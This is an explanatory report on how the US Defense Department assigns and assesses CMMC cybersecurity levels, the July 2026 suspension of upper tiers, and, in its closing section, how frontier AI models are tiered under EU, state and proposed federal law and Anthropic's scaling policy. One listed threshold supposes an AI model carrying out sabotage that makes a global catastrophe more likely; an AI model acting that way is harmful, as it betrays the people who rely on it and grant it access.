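The manufacturer defines which equipment a Level 3 assessment covers, but DoD's rules for doing so are stricter than at Level 2. Suppose the sales staff's laptops share a network with the chip designs, and company policy forbids putting designs on them. At Level 2, a private assessor would review the company's documentation for the laptops and might make a limited check. At Level 3, DIBCAC would assess the laptops as if they held the designs.

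Factory machines and test equipment get similar treatment. At Level 2, the manufacturer has to list them and show how it manages the risk they pose. At Level 3, they must meet the security requirements, although the manufacturer can protect an old machine by putting another device in front of it. DoD says it accepts some risk from less secure equipment at Level 2 to reduce the cost of assessments, but does not accept that risk at Level 3.

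If an outside IT company stores the chip designs for the manufacturer, DIBCAC must assess that company against the Level 3 requirements too. Cloud providers, however, need only meet the usual minimum of FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent, so a company in the top CMMC tier can keep its most sensitive CUI in a cloud service from FedRAMP's middle tier.

DIBCAC's assessors follow SP 800-172A, a NIST guide that breaks each requirement into smaller objectives. They can examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test whether a security measure works. A requirement is met only if the company meets every applicable objective. The company keeps its evidence for six years and gives the assessors a hash of the files, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered them.

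The assessors concentrate on the 24 additional requirements but may recheck some of the 110. If the company fails one of the 110, the assessors can pause the assessment, end it, or let the company fix the problem. DIBCAC decides how serious the failure is.

Each of the 24 Level 3 requirements is worth one point, whereas Level 2 requirements are worth one, three or five. A company that meets all 24 gets final Level 3 status. For conditional status, it needs at least 80% of the points, which means 20 of the 24, and must already meet certain critical requirements. If DIBCAC cannot confirm by the 180-day deadline that the company has met the rest, the conditional status expires.

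A Level 3 status lasts three years, counted from the date of the conditional status if there was one. To renew it, the company needs a new private assessment and a new DIBCAC assessment. It must also confirm its compliance every year, separately for Level 2 and Level 3. A merger or a major expansion of the network can require a new assessment sooner.

### What the 24 requirements add

Most of the 110 requirements at Level 2 are standard precautions, but several of the 24 at Level 3 assume that a skilled attacker will sometimes get in.

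| Subject | Level 2 | Level 3 addition |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to attacks | The company can detect, contain and recover from incidents | A security operations center covers the network around the clock, though staff may work remotely or on call |
| Finding weaknesses | The company scans for known flaws and reviews its controls periodically | Experts try to break in at least once a year, using automated tools and their own methods |
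| Connecting devices | The company controls connections to outside systems | Only equipment and other resources that the company owns, provides or issues may connect |

Suppose an intruder logs in to the chip manufacturer's network with a stolen password at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. At Level 2, the company could meet its requirements by recording the login and having an employee review the records on Monday. At Level 3, someone must be available to respond that night.

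The rule on devices would also stop an engineer from connecting a personal laptop, while a Level 2 company could allow this under controlled conditions. When one commenter asked how the rule would affect outside IT providers, DoD replied that a company "provisions" a provider when it adds the provider's services to its network, so the company can still use an outside provider.

NIST left some details of these requirements blank, such as how often a company must run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into its systems. DoD filled them in, so Level 3 companies cannot choose easier schedules. Assessors still need judgment, because a company could run a penetration test every year and learn very little from it.

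### The reasons DoD gave

Under CMMC 1.0, private assessors would have checked companies at every level. In 2023, the Department of Defense proposed to assess Level 3 itself and leave Level 2 certification to private assessors. It briefly discussed its reasons in responses to public comments on the 2024 rule.

DoD's main stated reason for assessing Level 3 itself is that it needs "increased confidence" that a company can protect certain CUI against advanced persistent threats. It gave this reason in reply to commenters who had suggested other ways of choosing Level 3 contracts, such as by the size of the acquisition program. DoD said those alternatives had no bearing on this need. It also reserved the right to decide when the government should do the assessment.

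In another answer, DoD said it expected only 1% of defense contractors to need a Level 3 assessment, and judged that losing their information would be harmful enough to justify the extra expense.

When a commenter proposed that DoD's assessors take the same training as private ones, DoD replied that its DIBCAC assessors already have better credentials, including industry certifications and security clearances, and must take the CMMC certification exams. Private assessors need a background investigation, but it does not give them a clearance.

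These answers explain why DoD wanted a more demanding assessment, but they do not show that only the government could do it. DoD could have created a class of private assessors with clearances and extra training. Some of the reasons for using DIBCAC therefore have to be inferred from how the program works.

### Other likely reasons

One reason is that DoD has a direct interest in the information. If a spy steals the chip design, the Army loses its advantage at night, while a private assessor loses at most some business and reputation. John Ellis, a DCMA official, gave a similar reason in 2020 for continuing the agency's own assessments after CMMC began. Doubleday reported him saying that the government had "an independent interest in certain programs". At the time, DoD still planned to use private assessors at every CMMC level, so his remark is only indirect evidence about Level 3.

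Another likely reason is that a company chooses and pays its C3PAO, so an assessor known for being strict could lose customers. One commenter compared letting a private body manage the assessors to a fox guarding a henhouse. DoD responded to such concerns with conflict-of-interest rules, including a 36-month ban on assessing a company that the assessor has helped to prepare, but companies still pay their assessors. DIBCAC's assessors do not depend on income from the companies they assess, but DoD has not said that this is why it uses them at Level 3.

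Government assessors may also have access to classified reports about how foreign attackers work. An assessor who knew that attackers had recently broken into other chip makers through their test equipment could examine that equipment more closely. But DIBCAC must still score a company against published requirements, so it cannot fail a company for lacking a protection they don't include.

### How many companies, and what DIBCAC can handle

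The small number of Level 3 companies makes government assessment possible. The table uses the rounded estimates from DoD's briefing on choosing levels.

| Level | Companies | Share of total | Assessments a year, once all are in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 64.7% | 140,000, all by the companies themselves |
| 2 | 75,000 | 34.6% | 25,000, mostly by private assessors |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.7% | 500, all by DIBCAC |

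The top tier covers 1,500 of 216,500 companies, or about 0.7%, which DoD rounds to 1% in the rule. It covers about 2% of companies with CUI.

DIBCAC would need to do about 50 times as many assessments if it also took on Level 2. Without private assessors at that level, DoD would have had to rely on self-assessment or build a far larger agency.

Even 500 assessments a year would be a big increase for DIBCAC, which assessed 357 organizations between mid-2019 and October 2024, or fewer than 70 a year. The comparison is rough, because DIBCAC may have assessed some organizations more than once, and a Level 3 assessment focuses on 24 requirements instead of 110.

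Based on the 2020 timings, a team that handled one company at a time would spend a week on site and about 30 days on the report, so it could finish about ten assessments a year. DIBCAC would then need 50 teams for Level 3. The 274 people it originally planned to employ could fill 50 teams of five, leaving 24 for all other work. Teams could finish more assessments by visiting one company while writing the report on another.

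Assessments also cost companies money. DoD estimates the cost at up to $117,768 per assessment, and a Level 3 company needs two in every three-year cycle. It must pay for the additional protections too, such as round-the-clock monitoring, which continues between assessments and may be a heavy expense for a small manufacturer.

### The government check on private assessors

DIBCAC is also the only body that DoD authorizes to assess the C3PAOs, according to DCMA. Its CMMC team was already explaining its methods to prospective C3PAOs in April 2021, well before the current rules, as the slides for its *Candidate C3PAO Brown Bag* (2021) show.

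DIBCAC checks how well a C3PAO protects its records of clients' weaknesses. It also assesses the Cyber AB, because sensitive information could accumulate there.

DoD does not charge C3PAOs for this assessment, and they do not receive a CMMC certificate for passing it. Some C3PAOs are also defense contractors, and DoD did not want to give them a free certificate that their competitors would have to pay for.

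Passing DIBCAC's assessment shows that a C3PAO can protect its clients' sensitive information, but not that it judges their security well. C3PAOs follow procedures published by the Cyber AB, not DIBCAC. DIBCAC sees some of their work when it rechecks Level 2 requirements during a Level 3 assessment, but only for the few companies that apply for Level 3.

DIBCAC can also reassess a company at any level if there are signs of security problems or noncompliance, though DoD expects this to be rare. If DIBCAC finds that the company does not comply, its result overrides any earlier self-assessment or C3PAO certificate, and DoD's records will show that the company has no current CMMC status. The government can therefore correct a C3PAO's mistake if something draws DIBCAC's attention to it.

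### Objections and replies

Commenters on the 2024 rule warned that there would be too few private and government assessors, and asked DoD to forecast the demand for Level 3. DoD replied that it had accounted for planned changes in DCMA's staffing, would phase in the levels, and expected the market to supply enough assessors. That may work for Level 2, where more firms can become C3PAOs if demand rises. At Level 3, a company facing a long wait cannot use another assessor, and DIBCAC can grow only if DoD gives it more people. DoD has not had to test whether DIBCAC can keep up, because program offices have been unable to require Level 3 since July 2026.

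One commenter proposed that DIBCAC assess Levels 2 and 3 in one visit, which could save companies time. DoD refused, saying this would unfairly benefit companies that need Level 3. The benefit would be unfair if DIBCAC's visit replaced an assessment that other companies have to buy, but DoD could have charged for the Level 2 part. Its refusal leaves Level 3 companies preparing for two sets of assessors.

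DoD is also the customer for the night sight, and it both sets the security requirements and decides whether the manufacturer meets them. This could make its assessors too strict, since DoD suffers if the design leaks, or too lenient if only one company can make the chip. The program office that needs the chip does not conduct the assessment, which provides some separation. The published scoring rules also limit what DIBCAC can demand or overlook.

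The appeals process is less reassuring because Level 3 disputes stay within DIBCAC, where a quality assurance team considers them. A Level 2 company that cannot settle a dispute with its C3PAO can appeal to the Cyber AB, which has the final say, but Level 3 companies have no comparable outside body within the program.

Private and government assessors may also interpret the same requirement differently. The Cyber AB is responsible for interpreting Level 2 assessments and DIBCAC for Level 3, yet DIBCAC can recheck the Level 2 requirements. Two commenters worried that DIBCAC could end a Level 3 assessment because of something a C3PAO had accepted, but DoD left that power in place.

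Both groups use the same scoring method and NIST procedures for the 110 requirements, which should prevent many disagreements. When they do disagree, DIBCAC's view prevails. The manufacturer could therefore pay for and pass a private assessment and still have to redo part of its security before DIBCAC will continue its own.

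## November 2025 to December 2026: level assignment in practice and the suspension of the upper tiers

When CMMC levels entered contracts in November 2025, DoD advised program offices to rely mainly on self-assessments for the first year. Some offices seem to have moved faster. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that some offices started putting Level 2 assessment requirements in solicitations in 2026. It does not specify whether these were self-assessments or private assessments. But DoD later ordered officials to remove private assessments from active solicitations, so at least a few offices had probably required them.

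No public figures appear to show how many contracts DoD has placed at each level, or how often the level was wrong. The available evidence is indirect and comes from what suppliers report and from how DoD trains its staff and marks its documents.

### Prime contractors that ask for Level 2 just in case

The most visible errors are in subcontracts. CSIS reports that prime contractors and some government solicitations have increasingly required Level 2 of small subcontractors whose current work does not involve CUI. Under DoD's method, those companies need Level 1 at most.

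Prime contractors do this because they are unsure what they will have to share later, and CSIS compares the practice to an insurance policy. In the night-sight example, the crate maker receives only delivery schedules, so Level 1 is enough. But if the Army changes the shape of the sight, the crate maker may need a drawing of the housing to cut new padding. A prime contractor that had asked only for Level 1 would then have to find another supplier or wait while the crate maker prepared for Level 2. Asking for Level 2 from the start avoids the delay, and the crate maker bears most of the cost.

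Most companies get their level from another company, not from DoD, so cautious prime contractors could put more of them in the wrong tier than program offices do. The government's process for challenging CUI designations doesn't help the crate maker, because both companies agree that the delivery schedules are not CUI. The crate maker can only negotiate, pay for Level 2 or turn down the work.

### Training for the people who choose

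The Defense Acquisition University, which trains DoD's purchasing staff, offers three voluntary online courses on CMMC. The introductory course opened in February 2025 and is mainly for people who deliver secure systems or decide what cybersecurity a contract requires. The CMMC Program Management Office thought it would be beneficial for about 113,000 people, or 70% of the intended audience, to complete it within a year of the program's start. GAO found that 267 people, about 0.2% of that number, had completed it by September 2025.

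Another course, for senior officials, covers how to select a level and when a waiver may be appropriate. It opened in July 2025, and 18 people had completed it by September. The remaining course, for managers and contracting officers, had just opened, and GAO gives no completion figure for it.

These figures show how few people had prepared before the first contracts with CMMC levels. They don't measure how many had training by the time they chose a level. Program managers could also have learned the method from the university's public webinars or DoD's January 2025 memo. Still, hardly anyone had taken the course that explains the difference between FCI and CUI, which a program office needs to know first.

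The CMMC Program Management Office saw value in having much of the purchasing workforce take the courses, but it could not require them to. Officials under DoD's top acquisition official had that authority, and they told GAO they expected to decide in 2026.

### How a marking error becomes a tier error

A program manager who cannot tell FCI from CUI unaided will probably rely on document markings, which are often missing or wrong.

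Singh (2026), in a compliance vendor's guide for contractors, cites a 2023 review by DoD's Inspector General in which 70% of the document types examined had no marking or an outdated one. Outdated markings include "FOUO" (For Official Use Only), which the CUI system was supposed to replace. The 70% refers to document types, so it does not show what share of individual documents DoD marks incorrectly.

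There is less evidence about over-marking. CSIS warns that designating too much data as CUI can bring unnecessary systems and employees into an assessment, but does not estimate how often this happens. In 2026 DoD asked companies for comments on CMMC. Its chief information officer's office then wrote that "inconsistent" marking had created "operational friction", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Companies have a financial reason to complain about too much CUI, but the office said defense leaders had identified the same problem.

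Suppose the machine shop's bracket contract otherwise involves only FCI, and the program office relies on DoD's markings and applies the minimum levels in the January 2025 memo.

| Marking error | Correct level | Level the program office chooses |
|---|---|---|
| DoD marks a drawing from a public bolt catalog as Controlled Technical Information | Level 1 (Self) | Level 2 (C3PAO) |
| DoD forgets to mark a restricted drawing of a military part | Level 2 (C3PAO) | Level 1 (Self) |
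| DoD gives the restricted drawing a category from outside the Defense group | Level 2 (C3PAO) | Level 2 (Self) |

Wrongly marking the bolt drawing forces the shop either to spend money on meeting 110 requirements instead of 15 and hiring an assessor, or to give up the contract. The shop therefore has an incentive to notice the mistake and challenge the marking.

The unmarked drawing is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look for the error. The contracting officer confirms that the shop has a Level 1 status and awards the contract. If the shop sends the drawing to a subcontractor, the shop will probably choose Level 1 for that company too. Both companies still have a duty to protect the drawing but may not know it.

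With the wrong category, the shop still has to meet the 110 requirements. What it escapes is a check by anyone outside the company.

Singh tells contractors that the marking system is unreliable and that their obligations depend on their contract clauses. That is sound legal advice, but it does not solve the tiering problem, because the program office may have used the same markings to choose the level in the contract.

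The suggestions DoD received included giving clearer guidance on common types of data and requiring "portion marking", in which the author marks each paragraph or part of a document separately. If only two pages of a 60-page specification contained CUI, portion marking would let the prime contractor remove them and send the rest to a Level 1 supplier.

### What DoD suspended on July 13, 2026

On July 13, 2026, DoD suspended Phase 2, which would have made private assessments routine from November 10. Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies and Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, each issued a memorandum, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*. Davies's office set up a CMMC Reform Task Force to review the program in 60 days.

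An attachment to the chief information officer's memo, from the Department of Defense, tells officials what to do during the suspension:

- Program offices may require only Level 1 (Self) or Level 2 (Self). They may not require Level 2 (C3PAO) or Level 3 (DIBCAC).
- If an open solicitation already requires one of the upper levels, the program office must send the contracting officer a corrected requirements document. The contracting officer must then amend the solicitation as soon as practicable.
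- If an existing contract requires one of the upper levels, the contracting officer must remove it before exercising the next option or during the next scheduled administrative change.
- Nobody may grant waivers while the review continues.

Contractors with CUI must still follow DFARS 252.204-7012. DoD said it would enforce the 110 requirements through self-assessments and "select Government-led assessments", but did not say how many of these it would conduct or how it would choose the companies. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) adds that DoD would use a list of ten security standards, called "Brilliant at the Basics", as a practical benchmark. The ten standards do not appear to replace the 110 requirements, which the Department of War's *About CMMC* still lists for Level 2.

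The drawings and chip designs are as sensitive as they were before July 13, and Level 2 still requires the same controls. Engineers who had to use a second login step before opening a drawing must still do so, but DoD now accepts the company's own statement that they do, unless it selects the company for a government check.

Level 3 is different because assigning it adds 24 requirements, so a contract that moves from Level 3 to Level 2 (Self) loses those requirements as well as the DIBCAC assessment. The attachment allows program offices to require additional protections consistent with law and regulation, so an office could perhaps write some of the 24 into a contract, but it could not make a CMMC assessment of them a condition of award. Few contracts are likely to have lost Level 3 this way, since DoD had not planned to make that level available until Phase 2.

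### Who decides what during the suspension

| Question | Before July 13, 2026 | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contract involve CUI? | The program office decides | The program office decides |
| Does the CUI call for a private assessment? | The program office decides, using DoD's minimums and phase-in advice | DoD's leaders have ruled it out |
| Is the CUI critical enough for Level 3? | The program office would decide, from Phase 2 on | DoD's leaders have ruled it out |
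| Can the contract skip its assessment? | An acquisition executive decides, if the program office asks | No |
| Which other companies should the government check? | DIBCAC chooses | DoD chooses, by a method it has not described |

The program office's choice of level now depends on whether the contractor will handle CUI, and no longer on how much damage a leak would do. A program manager can still weigh a technology's importance or the threat from foreign spies when deciding on extra protections, but the contract will be at Level 2 (Self) either way. Of the three marking errors in the bracket example, the wrong category no longer changes the level, but the other two still do.

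In January 2027, if the suspension is still in force, the Army will have to issue its night-sight solicitation at Level 2 (Self), even though the winner will receive the breakthrough chip design. The four companies that were ready for Level 3 will get no credit for being ready. The startup that could not get a waiver will no longer need one and can bid after assessing itself, provided it meets the separate rules for access to classified test results. The program office could write round-the-clock monitoring into the contract and ask DIBCAC to assess the winner, but DIBCAC would decide whether to do so, possibly after the company had received the design.

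The suspension could also make the levels harder to restore. A contract for soldiers' personnel records and a contract for the chip design will both show "Level 2 (Self)", so DoD will not be able to tell from the level which one needs an outside assessment. Under the attachment, program managers must still identify the information security requirements for each planned contract, but they are not asked to record the level they would have chosen.

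DoD addressed these instructions to its own officials, so the attachment does not stop a prime contractor from requiring its suppliers to get a private assessment. Prime contractors that already demanded Level 2 as a precaution may continue to do so. A company that already has a C3PAO certificate can still use it, because contracting officers accept a status above the required level.

### Can a memo override the regulation?

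DoD did not amend 32 CFR Part 170, under which program managers are responsible for choosing the level. Whether DoD can limit that choice by memo depends on how one reads the regulation.

The phase-in schedule favors DoD. Under the regulation, DoD "intends" to require private assessments in Phase 2 and may require them in Phase 1 at its discretion. This wording describes a plan more than a duty, and it gives the discretion to the department rather than to individual program managers. A department can generally tell its staff how to use its discretion. Under Section 170.5, program managers are also to consider other relevant policies, which could include the memo.

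However, US agencies generally have to follow their own regulations until they amend them. If no combination of the factors in section 170.5 can lead to Level 3, weighing them has no effect on the level. The regulation also provides for waivers, which the memo stops.

A short suspension is easier to defend than a long one, because DoD could describe a few months' delay as an adjustment to the phase-in. From November 10, 2028, however, the regulation calls for the applicable level in all covered contracts, with waivers as the only exception. Keeping the upper levels out of contracts after that date would be much easier to defend if DoD amended the rule.

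Lawyers advising contractors have treated the suspension as effective. Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* tells clients that program managers may still designate the two self-assessed levels and describes the suspension as immediate but temporary. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* advises contractors to expect changes to solicitations and contracts and to compare them with their own compliance. Wiley called the pause a big deal with little immediate impact. This advice is about contractors' next steps and does not settle how much a memo can change.

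No court appears to have ruled on the question, and it may never reach one. C3PAOs have the most to lose, having spent money preparing for a market that DoD has put on hold. But CMMC gives no one rights they can enforce against the government, and GAO generally does not hear complaints that a requirement is too loose.

### The department's case

According to MeriTalk, Davies said that high compliance costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated regulatory deadlines were together driving small businesses and new entrants away from DoD contracts. Duffey spoke of "paralyzing costs" and presented the suspension as part of a wider effort to cut bureaucracy. DoD was also trying to buy faster and attract commercial companies that had not worked for it before.

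CSIS suggests that without the suspension, DoD would have needed a large number of waivers to keep purchases on schedule once Phase 2 began in November. CMMC officials had told GAO that they could use waivers to manage risks such as a shortage of assessors. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying problems and that frequent use could undermine the program. The suspension at least treats all companies alike, whereas waivers would have gone to contracts whose program managers asked for them.

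Davies said at a cybersecurity conference in September that an assessment shows a company's compliance at a single point in time, while security has to be continuous and keep pace with attackers. She also said that CMMC did nothing to help manufacturers keep their production lines running through an attack.

She is right that the 110 requirements mainly protect information. An attack that stopped the machine shop's cutting machines for a month could delay the truck without exposing any drawings. CMMC's rules do cover factory equipment, but as a place where CUI might be at risk. Her argument about timing is a weaker reason for the suspension, because a Level 2 self-assessment, which a company does only every three years, is also a check at a single point in time.

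### The critics' case

Katie Arrington (2026), a former DoD chief information officer, accepts in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that the program needs work but says this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the C3PAOs, told DoD that self-assessment does not work and that government audits are not feasible at the necessary scale. It supports cutting unnecessary costs, duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. The Cyber AB has an interest in keeping private assessments, but DoD's estimate of 75,000 Level 2 companies supports its point about scale.

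Independent evidence also weighs against relying on self-assessment. According to CSIS, a 2022 review by DoD's Inspector General found that all ten research contractors it examined were violating NIST's standards. Ten companies are too few to represent the industry, but they had all been responsible for their own compliance for years. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their self-assessment scores even as those scores reached a record high. If the companies do not trust the scores, DoD cannot take the increase as proof of better security.

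Much of the disagreement is about which costs the suspension removes. DoD estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first private Level 2 assessment, including its own preparation, while the Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. If both estimates are roughly right, most of the money goes toward security measures that contractors with CUI have had to take since the end of 2017. To comply, a company that assesses itself must still pay for those measures.

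Such a company risks liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Employees can also sue on the government's behalf. Law360's *DOD’s Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* warns that the suspension may increase this risk. One likely reason is that a company without an outside assessor has only its own judgment to support the score it gives DoD.

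The threat of a lawsuit may make some companies more careful, but it is a poor substitute for an assessment. Singh counts nine settlements over contractors' cybersecurity in the 2025 fiscal year, worth $52 million in total. Whistleblowers started five of the cases. These cases came after the contractors had received the government's business, whereas an assessor can find a weakness before a contractor receives technical drawings.

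Davies said the assessors had asked how DoD would prove that contractors follow federal policy, and she acknowledged that DoD still had to answer.

### The review through December 2026

The task force first met on July 16. DoD asked companies for comments by August 14, and its questions went beyond costs. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, DoD asked, for example, whether self-assessments had made companies' security more dynamic or whether companies did them only to comply.

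Davies said that by September 9 DoD had received over 1,100 responses totaling more than 10,000 pages, and that more than half of the respondents favored the pause and some degree of reform. The respondents were not a random sample, and many would have had to pay for an assessment. But Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI*, from a firm that sells CMMC services, also commended the pause, because the existing model would not scale to the more than 100,000 companies that need it. It proposed reserving independent checks for certain CUI categories and types of contract. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to DoD's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

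Federal News Network published two articles on the results in late October. The first, on October 26, drew on internal DoD summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry, according to Hive Systems. The summaries may have left out some of the responses Davies counted. Companies complained about software licenses, specialized systems and documentation, and were unsure which information they had to protect. Some also named the cost of private assessments. Federal News Network questioned whether the assessments were the main burden, since many complaints concerned requirements companies already had to meet.

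The next day, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described short- and medium-term steps that the task force had outlined. Hive Systems' summary includes these options:

| Option | Likely effect on tier assignment |
|---|---|
| Mark CUI more clearly | Fewer program offices would start from the wrong category |
| Explain better which systems need protection | None on the level, but companies could apply it to fewer systems |
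| Give assessors more consistent guidance | None |
| Recognize work done under other security frameworks | None on the level, but companies could reuse existing evidence |
| Change the deadlines for fixing gaps | None |
| Move to the newer edition of SP 800-171 | None on the level, but Level 2's requirements would change |
| Restart Phase 2 in a narrower form | Program offices could again require private assessments for some contracts |

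The task force's final report was due in mid-September, but DoD had approved none of these options as of October 30, according to Hive Systems. DoD does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, almost a month after Phase 2 should have begun.

If DoD resumed requiring private assessments, but only for certain categories of CUI, as Redspin proposed, accurate marking would matter more. The category on a drawing would again determine whether anyone outside the company checked the company's security. DoD would also have to decide who could make exceptions, because a program manager who knew that a critical drawing had the wrong category would need the authority to require an assessment anyway.

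## 2023 to 2026: who assigns risk tiers to frontier AI models

The company that built a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, usually decides for itself whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. No government assigns levels to these models the way DoD assigns CMMC levels to contracts. The European Union sorts models into two classes, mainly by how much computation went into training them. California and New York use computation and revenue to decide which developers must publish safety plans.

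In 2023 governments seemed likely to take a larger role in assigning risk tiers to frontier AI models. OpenAI was openly calling for licenses for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The US government has since opposed state rules on frontier AI, fearing that they would slow development. CSIS sees signs of agreement on a lighter approach, in which developers write and publish their own safety frameworks.

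### The EU's presumption and the Commission's power to designate

The EU's AI Act has a higher class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025.

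Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in the higher class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Developers often estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process the token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which add up to the 6.

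Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold. The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. This takes another 2 × 10^24 operations. The Act counts cumulative training compute, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

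The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. If it had planned the second round from the start, it would have to notify the Commission before finishing the model.

With its notification, the company can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, as an exception, it poses no systemic risk. It could show that the model performs far below the leading ones despite its expensive training. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the higher class.

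The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
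- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and it can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

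The provider therefore makes the first classification, but a public body can reject it. DoD has no similar step for rejecting a program office's choice of CMMC level. The computation threshold is also less uncertain than the adjectives in FIPS 199, because two people with the same training records should get nearly the same number. Its weakness is that it measures an input to training rather than how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, a model can become dangerous with less computation, and the Commission then has to notice the model and designate it individually or change the threshold.

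### California and New York classify the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

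The table applies the thresholds to the example model and to a larger one, with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens.

| Model | Developer's revenue | Training operations | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | $200 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| Larger model | $200 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model from a smaller developer, with basic duties such as incident reporting |
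| Larger model | $2 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model from a large developer, which must also publish a safety framework |

The last two rows describe the same model, which could do the same damage whichever company has it. Revenue helps identify which companies can afford the paperwork but is of little use in judging how dangerous a model is.

Neither California nor New York rates how dangerous a model is. California requires each large developer to write a framework that sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer decides whether a model has reached a threshold. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, but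 cannot move a model to a higher tier. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

A company can also keep its legal framework separate from its better-known safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes itself as voluntary and leaves SB 53's requirements to separate documents. Violating the policy might therefore not be illegal.

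### The bills in Congress

The first of this year's federal proposals, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, largely followed the states. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also set a $50 million revenue minimum for frontier developers in general, while the states have no revenue test for that group.

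Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls it a national, risk-based framework. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, that version included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment and would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

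Trahan has since revised it, and two rival bills have appeared. The news outlet Transformer compared all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, and none has passed.

| Proposal | What the government would decide | What the developer would still decide |
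|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Whether to block a dangerous model | Probably its own thresholds, since the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Whether to approve an advanced model before release | When to apply |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Whether to block a model, and whether to limit how fast capabilities grow | Everyday safety decisions, with government evaluators inside the company |

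The regulator in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would most closely resemble a FedRAMP authorizing official, because the developer could not proceed without its approval. The SAFE AI Act would let evaluators see a model while the company was still using it only internally, but most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI. The policy originally set out increasingly strict levels of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model's capabilities crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the next level in place.

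Anthropic replaced most of that structure in February 2026. Semafor described the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new version has no such pledge. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI preferred honesty about these limits to leaving promises in place that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

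The July 2026 version has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophe
- replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems
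- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take and those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The consequences of crossing a threshold in this policy are therefore softer than those of a higher CMMC level, which a company must meet to win a contract that requires it.

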